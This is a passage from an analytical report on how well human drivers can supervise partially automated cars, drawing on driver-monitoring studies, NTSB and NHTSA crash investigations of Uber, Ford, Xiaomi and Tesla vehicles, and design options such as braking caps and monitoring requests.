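share of faults missed = share of time looking away × (1 − 1.5/g)

A driver who looks away 20% of the time in 15-second glances misses 18% of such faults. If the driver looks away just as much but in 2-second glances, the driver misses 5%. Shorter glances don't help when a fault leaves only 1.5 seconds to respond. The driver then misses 20% with either glance length, because looking away when the fault begins is enough to miss it.

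By this calculation, a driver who looked away for 60% of the time in 2-second glances would miss fewer faults (15%) than one who looked away for 20% of the time in 15-second glances. This is probably too optimistic, because the first driver looks at the road for only 1.3 s at a time, while people in Lu's experiments kept improving their picture of the traffic for at least 7 s. IIHS similarly says of the Tesla drivers that longer lapses increase the risk of a crash, but brief lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them has little value. Counting reminders or timing each one cannot establish which pattern is more dangerous.

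### How drivers get round the monitor

A driver can satisfy the torque sensor by moving the wheel with a knee while still holding a phone. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers stopped 3% of the reminders by moving the wheel with a part of the body other than the hands, usually a knee, and 14% by turning a dial on the steering wheel that also controls the speed. Tesla had designed the system to accept use of the dial as a sign of engagement. A weight on one side of the wheel could also apply a steady force without anyone touching the wheel.

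In 2023 Nordhoff and colleagues reported on interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and an early version of Full Self-Driving. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, participants misunderstood the check for hands on the wheel or found it easy to get around. Some knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system in unsafe conditions because they lacked experience or did not know its limits. A stricter sensor might stop the first group, but the second group would not learn from it where the automation can fail.

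Tesla now monitors drivers with a camera as well as steering torque, which makes it harder to fool the system by pressing a knee against the wheel. Drivers can still learn how long the system lets them look away, just as they learned the timing of the older reminders. Software changes can also have less effect than intended. CarExpert reported that after a Tesla recall added warnings to encourage attention, the US regulator found that drivers had to opt in to some of the changes and could reverse some of them.

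### From monitoring attention to managing it

Koopman argues that if a car's safety depends on a human supervisor, the car must actively help that person stay able to supervise, rather than only issue a warning when they stop watching. It could, for instance, hand back some of the driving before a long quiet stretch dulls the driver's attention, or limit use by someone who repeatedly ignores warnings. On this view, part of the responsibility moves from the driver to the manufacturer, which knows how the automation fails and can decide what people must do when using it.

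The survey by Cabrall and colleagues gives an idea of what such management could include. It sorts the recommendations in influential research on human supervision into six groups:

1. Avoid the supervising role, by leaving the person to drive or by automating the task fully.
2. Reduce the role, by limiting how long or under what conditions the automation runs.
3. Change how the role feels, so that people still believe they are driving or share the work with the car.
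4. Train or select people, or reward attention, for example with points in a game.
5. Support people's understanding, with clear displays of what the automation is doing and how reliable it is.
6. Use the surroundings, by fitting the task and the information to the situation on the road.

At least about 70% of the studies recommended remedies from each of the last two groups. Around half recommended reducing the role, and a similar share recommended training or rewards. Fewer than 20% proposed changing how the role feels, and fewer than 5% proposed avoiding it. These shares do not measure how well the remedies work. Studies of how to keep supervisors engaged are also unlikely to recommend having no supervisor.

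Some experiments support reducing the monitoring role. In 1996 Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored automation better after a period of doing the task by hand. When Scallen and colleagues switched control every 15, 30 or 60 s, however, people performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder. In a driving simulator, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers controlled the car better when it returned control on a fixed schedule than when it did so because they had been looking away. A car that hands over as soon as it detects inattention may therefore do so when the driver is least prepared.

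In a 2020 simulator experiment, Cabrall and colleagues tested a different role for the driver. Some of the students drove by hand, and the automation took over only if they looked away for too long. In one version, it also waited until the car was about to leave the road or hit something. That version intervened less often without making the drive less safe, and students liked it about as much as ordinary automation. Some of them never learned that the backup existed, with no appreciable ill effects. But the drives were under three minutes long. Over several months, an owner would surely notice that the car corrected their mistakes, and might then start to rely on it, as people do with automation they supervise.

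### Can monitoring make supervision work?

Mueller and colleagues are fairly optimistic. If drivers can learn the timing of a weak reminder within weeks, they can presumably learn the limits of a stricter one, and a manufacturer could set those limits to make drivers watch the road. Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments provide some support, since drivers who received reminders looked ahead much more than those who did not. Glances are also easier to change than drivers' trust in the car, and the calculation above suggests that shorter glances away from the road could prevent many late responses.

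Banks and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion in 2018 from videos of people using Autopilot on the road. They saw signs of complacency and too much trust, and argued that people are fully protected only when they either drive the car themselves or have no part in driving it. On this view, better monitoring postpones the problem. It removes the most obvious lapses, and manufacturers can then sell more reliable automation, whose drivers watch the road but no longer expect to intervene.

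Pessimists about driver monitoring are probably right about faults that a driver sees but leaves to the car. A gaze camera cannot prevent the resulting crashes, and drivers might even assume they are doing enough as long as it gives no warning. Optimists have the better case when a fault is obvious to anyone who looks and leaves several seconds to respond.

Crash data do not yet establish how much driver monitoring helps. The studies by Reagan and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues measured behaviour, not crashes. Tesla reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) than when its cars are driven manually with active safety features. That comparison combines the effects of the software, the driver, the monitoring and the conditions in which people choose to use the feature. To isolate the effect of monitoring, researchers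 would have to compare the same automation with stricter and weaker monitoring, among similar drivers on similar roads.

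## What crash investigations show about the time drivers had

Crash investigators can sometimes work out whether looking up would have prevented a particular crash, because modern cars record their speed, what their sensors detected and often where the driver was looking. From these records, investigators estimate when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard and how much time they would have had to act. Studies of driver monitoring cannot show this because they mostly measure where people look.

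### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Test car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
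| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Her class keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision but holds back braking for 1 s | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the car plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
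| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would keep walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent harsh braking for false alarms. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if braking could avoid the collision altogether, and by then it could not. Uber relied on the operator to brake in such an emergency, but the alert came far too late for her to do so.

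NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to respond. A driver would normally have seen the woman once the car came out of a bend, 3.9 s before impact. NTSB allows 2.1 s for the car to stop, which leaves about 1.9 s to start braking. The 1.9 s figure is cautious because a car covers less ground while braking than at constant speed. The car was 74 m away and needed about 22 m to stop, so the operator had about 2.6 s to start braking. Under the illustrative response times used earlier, with a median of 1.5 s, 72% of drivers would start braking within 1.9 s and 92% within 2.6 s. When the operator looked up, immediate full braking would not quite have stopped the car, but it would have made the impact much slower.

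The operator's attention therefore failed first, and the NTSB names her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

An attentive operator might still have lost some of the available time. Uber expected its operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. An operator following this instruction would have had to watch the woman and wait to see whether the car slowed down, much like the drivers who hit the rubbish bag on Volvo's test track.

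Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo's simulations suggest that the emergency braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per car to one. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

### Two Ford crashes into stationary cars

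BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways while a camera checks where they are looking. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hands-free at night hit stationary cars in separate crashes eight days apart, killing a total of three people. The table draws on NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

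| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 75 mph (limit 70) | 72 mph (limit 45) |
| Clear line of sight to the stationary car | About 12 s | About 5 s, if no other car blocked the view |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 s | Mostly on the central screen | Ahead, but apparently holding a phone in front of her |
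| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None | None |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last 5 s before the crash, he glanced at the road three times, for no more than about a second in total, and the final glance lasted 0.2 s. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which drivers took an average of 2 s to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 s, and 1.5 s after looking inside for less than 1.1 s. The San Antonio driver's longer glances away from the road lasted between 1 and 1.6 s, so each was fairly ordinary, but the problem was that he hardly looked at the road between them.

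The 12 s of visibility overstates how much time an attentive driver would have had. From far away at night, a stationary car looks much like one moving with traffic. Researchers often assume that drivers notice they are closing in on a car once its apparent width grows by about 0.003 radians per second. For a car 1.75 m wide, approached at 75 mph, this happens about 140 m away, 4.2 s before impact. To stop in time, a driver braking at 8 m/s² has to start at least 2.1 s before impact, which leaves 2.1 s to respond.

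An attentive driver may well have had other clues, such as hazard lights. The driver ahead of the Ford came upon the stationary car suddenly but managed to change lanes. The NTSB is therefore probably right that the Ford driver had enough time, but he had much less to spare than one would think from the 12 s figure.

The car's behaviour was also hard to learn from experience. To avoid sudden braking for bridges and signs, Ford designed its cruise control not to slow down for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving when the car was travelling above 65 mph. The limit was consistent, but drivers seldom meet a stationary car on a fast-moving motorway, and the owner's manual did not specifically mention it. A driver could use the system for months and watch it slow down for traffic hundreds of times without learning about the limit.

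In the Philadelphia crash, NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the legal limit of 0.08. The monitoring camera recorded her as looking ahead throughout the last 5 s before impact, but its picture showed her holding what looked like a phone above the steering wheel. The radar and camera system first detected the stationary car 0.4 s before impact, with the lowest possible confidence, and requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 s.

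Speed also shortened the time available. At 71 mph, a driver braking at 8 m/s² would have had about 3 s after the car came into view to start braking, compared with 6.7 s at the 45 mph limit. At the limit, the car would have been visible for only 58% longer, but the time to respond would have more than doubled because a slower car also takes less time to stop.

The NTSB concludes that the Philadelphia driver had an adequate opportunity to respond, but this is less certain than it is for the San Antonio driver. Another car swerved out of the lane shortly before the crash, and the NTSB could not determine how long it had blocked her view. If the swerve revealed the stationary car only 2 s before impact, even a sober, attentive driver at that speed would have had little chance of stopping.

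Ford pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol and said it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations, according to Shepardson. NHTSA, which can order recalls, had three BlueCruise investigations pending at the time.

### A warning followed within seconds by a crash

In the crash of a Xiaomi SU7 in China's Anhui province on 29 March 2025, the driver responded before the impact. The car was driving itself under supervision at 116 km/h, at night, towards roadworks that closed its lane. According to Xiaomi's published log, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow at 22:44:24. The driver took over at 22:44:25, and the car hit a concrete barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, in a crash that killed three people.

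The warning therefore came roughly 2 to 4 s before impact. To stop from 116 km/h at 8 m/s², a driver has to start braking while the collision point is still 2 s away at that speed. If the warning came 2 s before impact, nobody could have stopped in time, and if it came 4 s before, the driver had about 2 s to start braking.

Taking over within about a second is faster than most drivers managed in the experiments on take-over requests. But the log shows that the driver at first pressed the brake pedal only about a third of the way, and the last confirmed speed before impact was about 97 km/h. The correction was therefore too weak to stop the car, though a stronger one might also have come too late.

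The main failure was that the warning left the driver too little time. The log does not show whether the driver could have seen the roadworks earlier. It is also not enough to determine how much a better response would have helped, because it comes from the manufacturer and gives times only to the second.

### How long hazards were visible before Autopilot crashes

A few well-documented crashes may be unusual. In its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use, and analysed 446 of them in detail (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 143 of these, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and for 109 of them, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

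| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 s | 8 | 7% |

The hazard was visible for at least 5 s in 59 of the 109 crashes (54%). To stop in time from 70 mph, a driver braking at 8 m/s² has to start about 2 s before the car would hit the hazard, so 5 s of visibility leaves 3 s to respond. Under the illustrative response times, 96% of drivers would respond within 3 s. In the crashes where the hazard was visible for 2 to 5 s, whether an attentive driver could have stopped depends heavily on the speed and the exact timing.

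NHTSA also identified how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver did not brake at all or braked less than a second before impact. Slow reactions alone are unlikely to explain this, because many drivers who noticed the hazard would have braked earlier, even if too late to avoid the crash.

NHTSA concludes that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving. Some may instead have seen the hazard and trusted the car to deal with it, as drivers did on Volvo's test track. How long a hazard was visible does not show which drivers trusted the car and which were looking at a phone. Both groups could also have met Autopilot's monitoring criteria, as NHTSA found the drivers in these crashes had.

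An earlier NHTSA analysis, from 2022, covered 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles or the scenes around them. Where video was available, the scene would have been visible for about 8 s on average before impact. Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact on average, and in most cases the collision warning sounded only immediately before the crash. The drivers had several seconds to notice the hazard, but hardly any time to respond after the warning sounded or Autopilot disengaged.

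When NHTSA closed the investigation in 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. The word "foreseeable" implies that the design was partly responsible, and Tesla had already recalled the cars because their controls might not keep drivers sufficiently engaged.

### When the driver's input causes the danger

Some drivers act in time but make the situation worse. In 55 of the 446 crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, the driver appears to have switched off Autopilot's steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed but no longer stayed in its lane. In 43 of the 55, the crash came less than 5 s after the driver's input.

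The design made this mistake easier. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and it stopped steering if the driver turned the wheel hard enough. The systems NHTSA tested from other manufacturers paused while the driver steered and then resumed by themselves. A driver used to such a system could reasonably expect a Tesla to do the same.

The accelerator can have a similar effect. In a June 2026 crash in Texas, the driver overrode the automation by pressing the accelerator, according to preliminary findings. If human input always takes priority, pressing the accelerator by mistake also overrides the automation. But a car that ignored the accelerator might prevent a driver from speeding up to avoid a collision.

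Analysts assessing supervisability should therefore count an intervention as a rescue only if it removes the danger. If they only counted how often drivers touch the controls before a crash, they would group a driver who avoids a lorry with one who accidentally switches off the steering.

### Two open inquiries into Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has two open inquiries into Full Self-Driving. One is the October 2025 preliminary evaluation of traffic violations, which include running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. NHTSA planned to assess how much time drivers had to respond. In September 2026, Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) still described the matter as a controversy, with further incidents since the evaluation opened.

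As the stop-line example showed, a driver may have only a second or two to react when the car runs a red light. Driving into an oncoming lane is easier to recognise, but the danger can approach faster. Two cars 100 m apart, each travelling towards the other at 50 km/h, meet in 3.6 s, whereas one car would take 7.2 s to reach a stationary obstacle at the same distance. NHTSA therefore has to consider the two kinds of violation separately, and an average response time would be of little use in assessing either.

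The other inquiry concerns cameras blinded by sun glare, fog or dust. NHTSA began it in 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) in March 2026. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the upgrade means NHTSA has found enough to suggest that the safety issue may be real and significant. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian.

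Full Self-Driving is supposed to alert the driver when its cameras can no longer see well. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect the poor visibility or did not give an alert until immediately before impact, according to the NHTSA report quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In each crash, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla later updated the detection of poor visibility, but further analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

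The alert therefore came too late to help, so drivers had to notice the danger themselves. Glare and fog make this harder because they can impair the driver's view at the same time as the camera's. The driver and the automation can then fail together, which weakens supervision because a supervisor is most useful when their mistakes are unrelated to the automation's.

NHTSA's July 2026 request for information suggests that the agency is also examining whether drivers would have understood the alert. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relying on reporting by the news site Electrek, says the request covers a 2024 change that turned the alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. A driver looking at the road could easily miss a silent yellow message, even if it appeared early enough. NHTSA also asked for material about an internal Tesla document on radar, which might show what the company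 knew about the limits of relying on cameras alone. Tesla had until 12 August to respond. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes an investigation or pushes for a recall.

### Why crash files leave out successful rescues

If a driver sees a stationary lorry, brakes and drives on, there is usually no crash report. Crash files therefore contain the faults that supervisors missed, but hardly any of those they caught.

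Suppose a car produces 10,000 faults that leave at least 5 s to respond, and drivers miss 1% of them. It also produces 100 faults that leave less than 2 s, and drivers miss 90% of those. Drivers are 90 times as likely to miss one of the faster faults, but the crash file will contain 100 crashes from the slower faults and 90 from the faster ones. Someone who reads only the file might conclude that both kinds are about equally hard to catch.

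The same reasoning applies to NHTSA's figures. The 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least 5 s show that people sometimes fail despite having plenty of time, but not how often. There might have been 100 such faults or 100,000. The eight crashes with less than 2 s give a better idea of how many faults of that kind occurred, because drivers can correct few of them in so little time. If those faults had been common, there should have been many more crashes.

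Even this conclusion is uncertain. NHTSA excluded 83 of the 446 crashes because it judged another vehicle to be at fault, and some of these probably involved a car cutting in suddenly. Fast-developing hazards may therefore be more common in the full record than in the table.

Many crashes also go unreported. US manufacturers have to report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 s of the crash, but they can only report the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later from the NTSB. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas many other manufacturers rely on customer complaints, so the difference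 in reported incidents is poor evidence that Teslas crash more.

Some cars already collect data that could help fill the gap. Ford's monitoring module saves data on the driver's gaze when an airbag deploys or when the driver brakes suddenly with BlueCruise on. If manufacturers collected such records across their fleets, researchers could compare late rescues with crashes. The records would still omit the best rescues, in which a driver notices a problem early and slows down gently.

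### Do supervised cars crash less?

Tesla reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) than with manual driving in its own cars. This is a better baseline than all cars on the road, which are older on average and often lack automatic emergency braking. Tesla also separates types of road, which avoids the common mistake of comparing motorway driving with city driving.

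But conditions also differ within one type of road. Suppose that cars crash once per million miles in good weather and four times per million in heavy rain, whether driving is manual or supervised. If 20% of manual miles but only 5% of supervised miles are in heavy rain, manual driving will have 1.6 crashes per million miles and supervised driving 1.15. Supervised driving would then appear 28% safer, even though it is no safer in either kind of weather. The same could happen if drivers take over before difficult junctions or roadworks.

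Crash-rate comparisons also depend on how crashes are counted. NHTSA found that Tesla receives data mostly for crashes that set off airbags, seat-belt tensioners or a similar device. Only 18% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021 set off airbags. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would therefore make Tesla look more than five times as safe even if the true rates were equal. Counting both groups the same way removes most of this error, but some Tesla crashes would still be missing because a car may fail to send data if the crash damages its antenna or there is no mobile signal.

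An analyst also has to decide how long to keep counting crashes as supervised after the automation switches off. An analyst who stopped immediately would class most crashes after an accidental steering override as manual driving. A 30 s window would include those crashes, but also some that the driver caused after taking over properly.

Independent evidence is less favourable. NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study in which Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 features did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The newest Level 2 cars were from the 2019 model year, so the result may not apply to current systems. The study also counted crashes whether or not drivers were using the Level 2 features at the time, which would dilute any benefit.

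Even if supervised cars crash less, this does not show that they could drive safely without a supervisor. Suppose a car would crash once every 10,000 miles if left alone, and its driver prevents 99 of every 100 crashes. Together they would crash once every million miles. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure even though the car would crash 100 times as often without the driver.

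## Designing behaviour that a person can supervise

Ford programmed its cruise control so that, at high speed, it would not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. This prevented needless braking, but drivers had little chance to learn about the limit before it mattered. Design choices like this one change the time available, the time needed, the failure rate or the miss rate, and improving one often worsens another.

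### Clear limits

Koopman divides the failures of driving automation into limitations and misbehaviours. A limitation is a predictable, evident boundary that the driver understands and can comfortably handle, such as a car never responding to traffic lights. A misbehaviour is something an ordinary driver cannot reasonably correct, such as a sudden swerve, a burst of acceleration or unexpected hard braking. A manufacturer cannot turn a misbehaviour into a limitation by mentioning it in the manual. Even for milder failures, a warning that the car "might not detect all traffic lights" is of little use, because drivers still do not know which lights to watch for. Ford's rule was predictable but not evident, so it does not fully meet Koopman's definition of a limitation.

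A manufacturer can create a clear limit by removing an ability that works only some of the time. This raises the failure rate in order to lower the miss rate. If the ability fails in a share f of cases, removing it multiplies the number of faults by 1/f, so removal reduces harm only if:

miss rate without the ability < f × miss rate with it

Removing an automated ability makes more sense when the ability is mediocre than when it is excellent. Suppose a car fails to stop at one red light in 100, and its driver misses half of these faults. Removing the car's ability to stop itself at red lights helps if the driver, now responsible for every light, misses fewer than one in 200, which most drivers could probably manage. If the car fails at only one light in 100,000 and the driver still misses half of the faults, the driver would have to miss fewer than one in 200,000 for removal to help, which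 is far harder.

The driver loses some convenience and a backup for when they overlook a light. A manufacturer could keep the backup by leaving drivers to stop at red lights and having the car brake only when they fail to brake in time. If a driver misses one red light in 10,000 and the car catches 99 in 100 of those, the car runs one red light in a million. Drivers might come to rely on this backup too, though perhaps less readily if it always brakes hard.

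### Keeping the car within its design domain

Koopman wants the car to enforce its own operational design domain by preventing the automation from being switched on outside it and handing control back to the driver in an orderly way when leaving it. Drivers may not know the limits, or may assume that a car advertised as very safe would enforce them. Some have used the feature outside its limits without trouble. Nobody can judge by eye how worn a lane marking has to be before a camera can no longer detect it.

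Enforcing the limits of a car's domain lowers its failure rate by preventing automated driving where faults are most common. Suppose a car drives 5% of its automated miles outside its domain, and produces a fault every 100 miles there and every 10,000 miles inside. Over 10,000 automated miles, it produces five faults outside the domain and about one inside, so enforcement would prevent 84% of all its faults.

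The notice a driver gets depends on the kind of boundary. The end of a motorway is on the map, so a car travelling at 120 km/h can give 30 s of notice by warning the driver 1 km ahead. A car may detect fog only after driving into it, or fail to detect it at all, as in the low-visibility crashes that NHTSA is investigating.

Enforcing a limit too literally can also create new risks. If the lane markings are worn for 100 m out of every 2 km, a car at 100 km/h that hands over at each worn patch gives the driver control 50 times an hour, for less than 4 s each time. It would be better to exclude the whole road from automated driving, even though the automation could handle 95% of it.

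### Early and gentle manoeuvres

A car that normally brakes early and gently for red lights gives its driver more time to notice when it is not going to stop. Steering early helps in the same way. Suppose a lorry is parked partly in the lane, and the car has to move 1 m sideways to pass it. A driver who steers hard, at 3 m/s², needs about 1.15 s to move over and straighten up. If the car normally begins to move over 4 s before it reaches the lorry but fails to do so, the driver has 2.85 s to start steering. If it normally begins 2 s before, the driver has 0.85 s. Under the illustrative response times used earlier, with a median of 1.5 s, 95% of drivers would steer in time in the first car and 8% in the second.

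To move over early, a car at 50 km/h has to recognise the lorry from 56 m away instead of 28 m, and it spends longer near oncoming traffic. If it starts to move before the driver has noticed the lorry, the driver may mistake the movement for a fault and intervene needlessly. Most of the benefit disappears if the car only sometimes moves over early, because drivers then learn that a late start is normal.

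### Caps on steering, braking and acceleration

A manufacturer can also limit how strongly the automation may act, which increases the time available when it does something wrong. For example, software or a separate controller could prevent the sideways acceleration from changing by more than j m/s² every second (written j m/s³). If a fault pushes the car sideways as hard as this cap allows, the car moves jt³/6 in t seconds. With 0.9 m between the car and the lane line, it reaches the line after:

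t = ∛(5.4/j)

The table uses the same illustrative response times and excludes the time needed to stop the drift. The last column shows how each cap limits driving on a bend with a radius of 500 m, which requires a sideways acceleration of 1.4 m/s² at 60 mph.

| Cap on the change in acceleration | Time to reach the line | Drivers who act in time | Distance needed to steer fully into the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
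| 5 m/s³ | 1.0 s | 17% | 8 m |
| 1 m/s³ | 1.8 s | 65% | 38 m |
| 0.2 m/s³ | 3.0 s | 96% | 188 m |

The strictest cap gives nearly all drivers enough time, but it would prevent the car from following many ordinary bends. The time available is inversely proportional to the cube root of the cap, so halving the cap adds only 26% to that time but doubles the distance the car needs to steer into the bend.

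A manufacturer could instead cap only departures from the lane, so that the car can steer as hard as the road requires. This cap would work only if the car could also check the shape of the road without the camera, for instance against a map. Otherwise, when the camera system misidentifies an old road marking as the edge of the lane, the software registers no departure.

A cap on acceleration can also prevent a car from responding to an emergency in time. A car limited to a sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² takes over 3 s to move 1 m, which is too slow to avoid a child who runs into the road. If the software may exceed the cap whenever it detects an obstacle, it can also swerve violently for an obstacle that does not exist. A braking cap of 3.5 m/s² protects the car behind from harsh braking for a shadow, but it doubles the stopping distance at 50 km/h from 14 m to 28 m. Uber's one-second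 delay before braking in Tempe was similarly meant to reduce braking for false detections, but it also delayed braking for real obstacles.

Some indirect evidence supports caps on steering. Drivers in Mole and colleagues' simulator very rarely left the road when the steering faults were mild. But caps don't help when the system fails to act, because a car that doesn't brake at a red light hasn't exceeded any cap.

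### Announcing a manoeuvre

If the car announces a lane change before it begins, the driver can judge the plan and cancel it. In the earlier lane-drift example, a fault with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² left drivers 1.34 s to respond, and 39% acted in time. With an announcement 3 s ahead, they would have 4.34 s, enough for more than 99% to act in time. But this assumes that the driver notices the announcement and can tell that the plan is wrong, which may take several seconds if they first have to check the next lane.

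A car that announces a lane change can either go ahead unless the driver objects or wait for the driver to approve. Suppose a driver ignores 30% of announcements, and one lane change in 1,000 would be dangerous. If the car goes ahead unless the driver objects, it carries out at least 30% of the dangerous lane changes. If it waits for approval, it carries out none of the dangerous ones the driver ignores, but it also holds up 30% of the safe ones. A driver who has approved 999 safe lane changes may well approve the next without looking.

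A car can announce only what its software plans to do, so if the software misses a red light, the car won't announce a stop. It could show at every junction whether it plans to stop or continue, but the driver would still have to compare this with the light. Projecting the planned path on the windscreen, as in *From Awareness to Intent*, can still help, though drivers who have seen hundreds of correct plans may stop checking them.

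### Displays of uncertainty

Some cars could show how confident the automation is, so that the driver knows when to pay more attention. This can help the driver correct faults sooner and miss fewer of them, provided that the confidence level drops before the automation fails. Lu describes a simulator experiment by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath in which a symbol appeared in unclear situations, such as when the vehicle ahead was driving between two lanes. When the automation then failed, drivers who had seen the symbol intervened with more time left before a collision.

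A continuous display also takes up attention, and drivers busy with something else may ignore it. If it often shows uncertainty when nothing is wrong, they learn to disregard it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Lu cites an experiment by Tijerina and colleagues in which this happened with a display of how well the car was tracking the lane lines.

Helping drivers notice a hazard does not always help them respond. *Supporting the changing driver's task* (van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) compared three interfaces for partial automation in a driving simulator. The first gave only sound warnings, the second added information and warnings behind the steering wheel, and the third used lights to direct attention outside the car and vibrated the seat when the driver had to intervene. The lights improved hazard detection and awareness in some scenarios, but neither of the more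 elaborate interfaces improved interventions. Van den Beukel and colleagues suspect that the third interface's combined signals were too annoying.

### Requests to monitor

A car that normally lets the driver look away can issue a monitoring request, which prompts the driver to watch the road for a while. The car keeps driving and prompts the driver to take over only if necessary. The driver can then do part of the work of taking over, such as looking up and understanding the scene, before a fault occurs.

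Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, tested the idea with 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator. The car travelled at 120 km/h while the participants worked on a screen task. It issued a monitoring request 6 s before each of six uncertain situations, such as a broken-down car on the hard shoulder. In two of these, a person or a piece of construction equipment started to enter the lane 2 s after the request, which left 4 s to respond. Another 16 employees drove the same route by hand.

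Drivers who intervened did so an average of 2.11 s after the situation became critical, compared with 1.70 s for those driving by hand. Gold and colleagues had expected about 2.5 s if drivers had not monitored the road first, based on their earlier experiment on take-over requests. Two seconds of watching the road therefore saved about 0.4 s. To give drivers those two seconds, the car had to detect the uncertain situation 67 m further away.

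Drivers did not intervene at all in 10 of the 33 cases in which they only watched, and in 2 of the 20 in which they also held the wheel. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.087), and drivers did not always follow the instruction they had received, so those who held the wheel may have been more cautious anyway. The car would have narrowly missed the person without any intervention. But some drivers said they had expected the automation to handle the situation, as on Volvo's test track. By contrast, about a fifth of the manual drivers changed lanes before anything had gone wrong.

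Lu tested monitoring requests more directly by comparing them with take-over requests alone. In a stationary simulator, 38 drivers played a tablet game while the car drove at 50 km/h towards zebra crossings. In one drive, a monitoring request came 12 s before each crossing, and a take-over request followed 7 s later if pedestrians stepped out. In the other, they received only the take-over request, 5 s before the car would hit the pedestrians.

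With the monitoring request, drivers were looking at the road in 61 of 68 cases when the take-over request came, compared with 15 of 67 without it. They also braked 0.44 s sooner on average, and braked needlessly at only one of 114 crossings without pedestrians. The car issued the monitoring request at every crossing, so it needed only a map and its own position and did not have to detect a pedestrian 12 s ahead.

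In a final drive, the system issued the monitoring request but did not follow it with a take-over request when pedestrians crossed. Drivers responded later than when they received both requests, and some did not respond at all. Until then, the system had always issued a take-over request when pedestrians crossed, so drivers had probably learned to wait for it. The monitoring request got them to watch the road, but not to take full responsibility for responding to what they saw.

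Frequent requests would also take away much of the benefit of automation. If a city street has a zebra crossing every 500 m, a car at 50 km/h reaches one every 36 s, and a 12-second monitoring request at each crossing would keep the driver watching for a third of the trip. In a Level 2 car, monitoring requests could even be harmful, because they imply that the driver need not watch the rest of the time.

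### Feeling what the automation does

Haptic designs communicate through touch. In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel while the driver also holds it, and the car follows their combined force. A driver who disagrees with the automation's steering feels the wheel pull the wrong way and can resist at once. In traded control, only the driver or the automation steers at a time. Haptic shared control mainly shortens the time needed to catch and correct a fault, because the driver's hands are already on the wheel and can feel a steering command before the car has moved far. It may also lower the miss rate, because the driver never stops steering.

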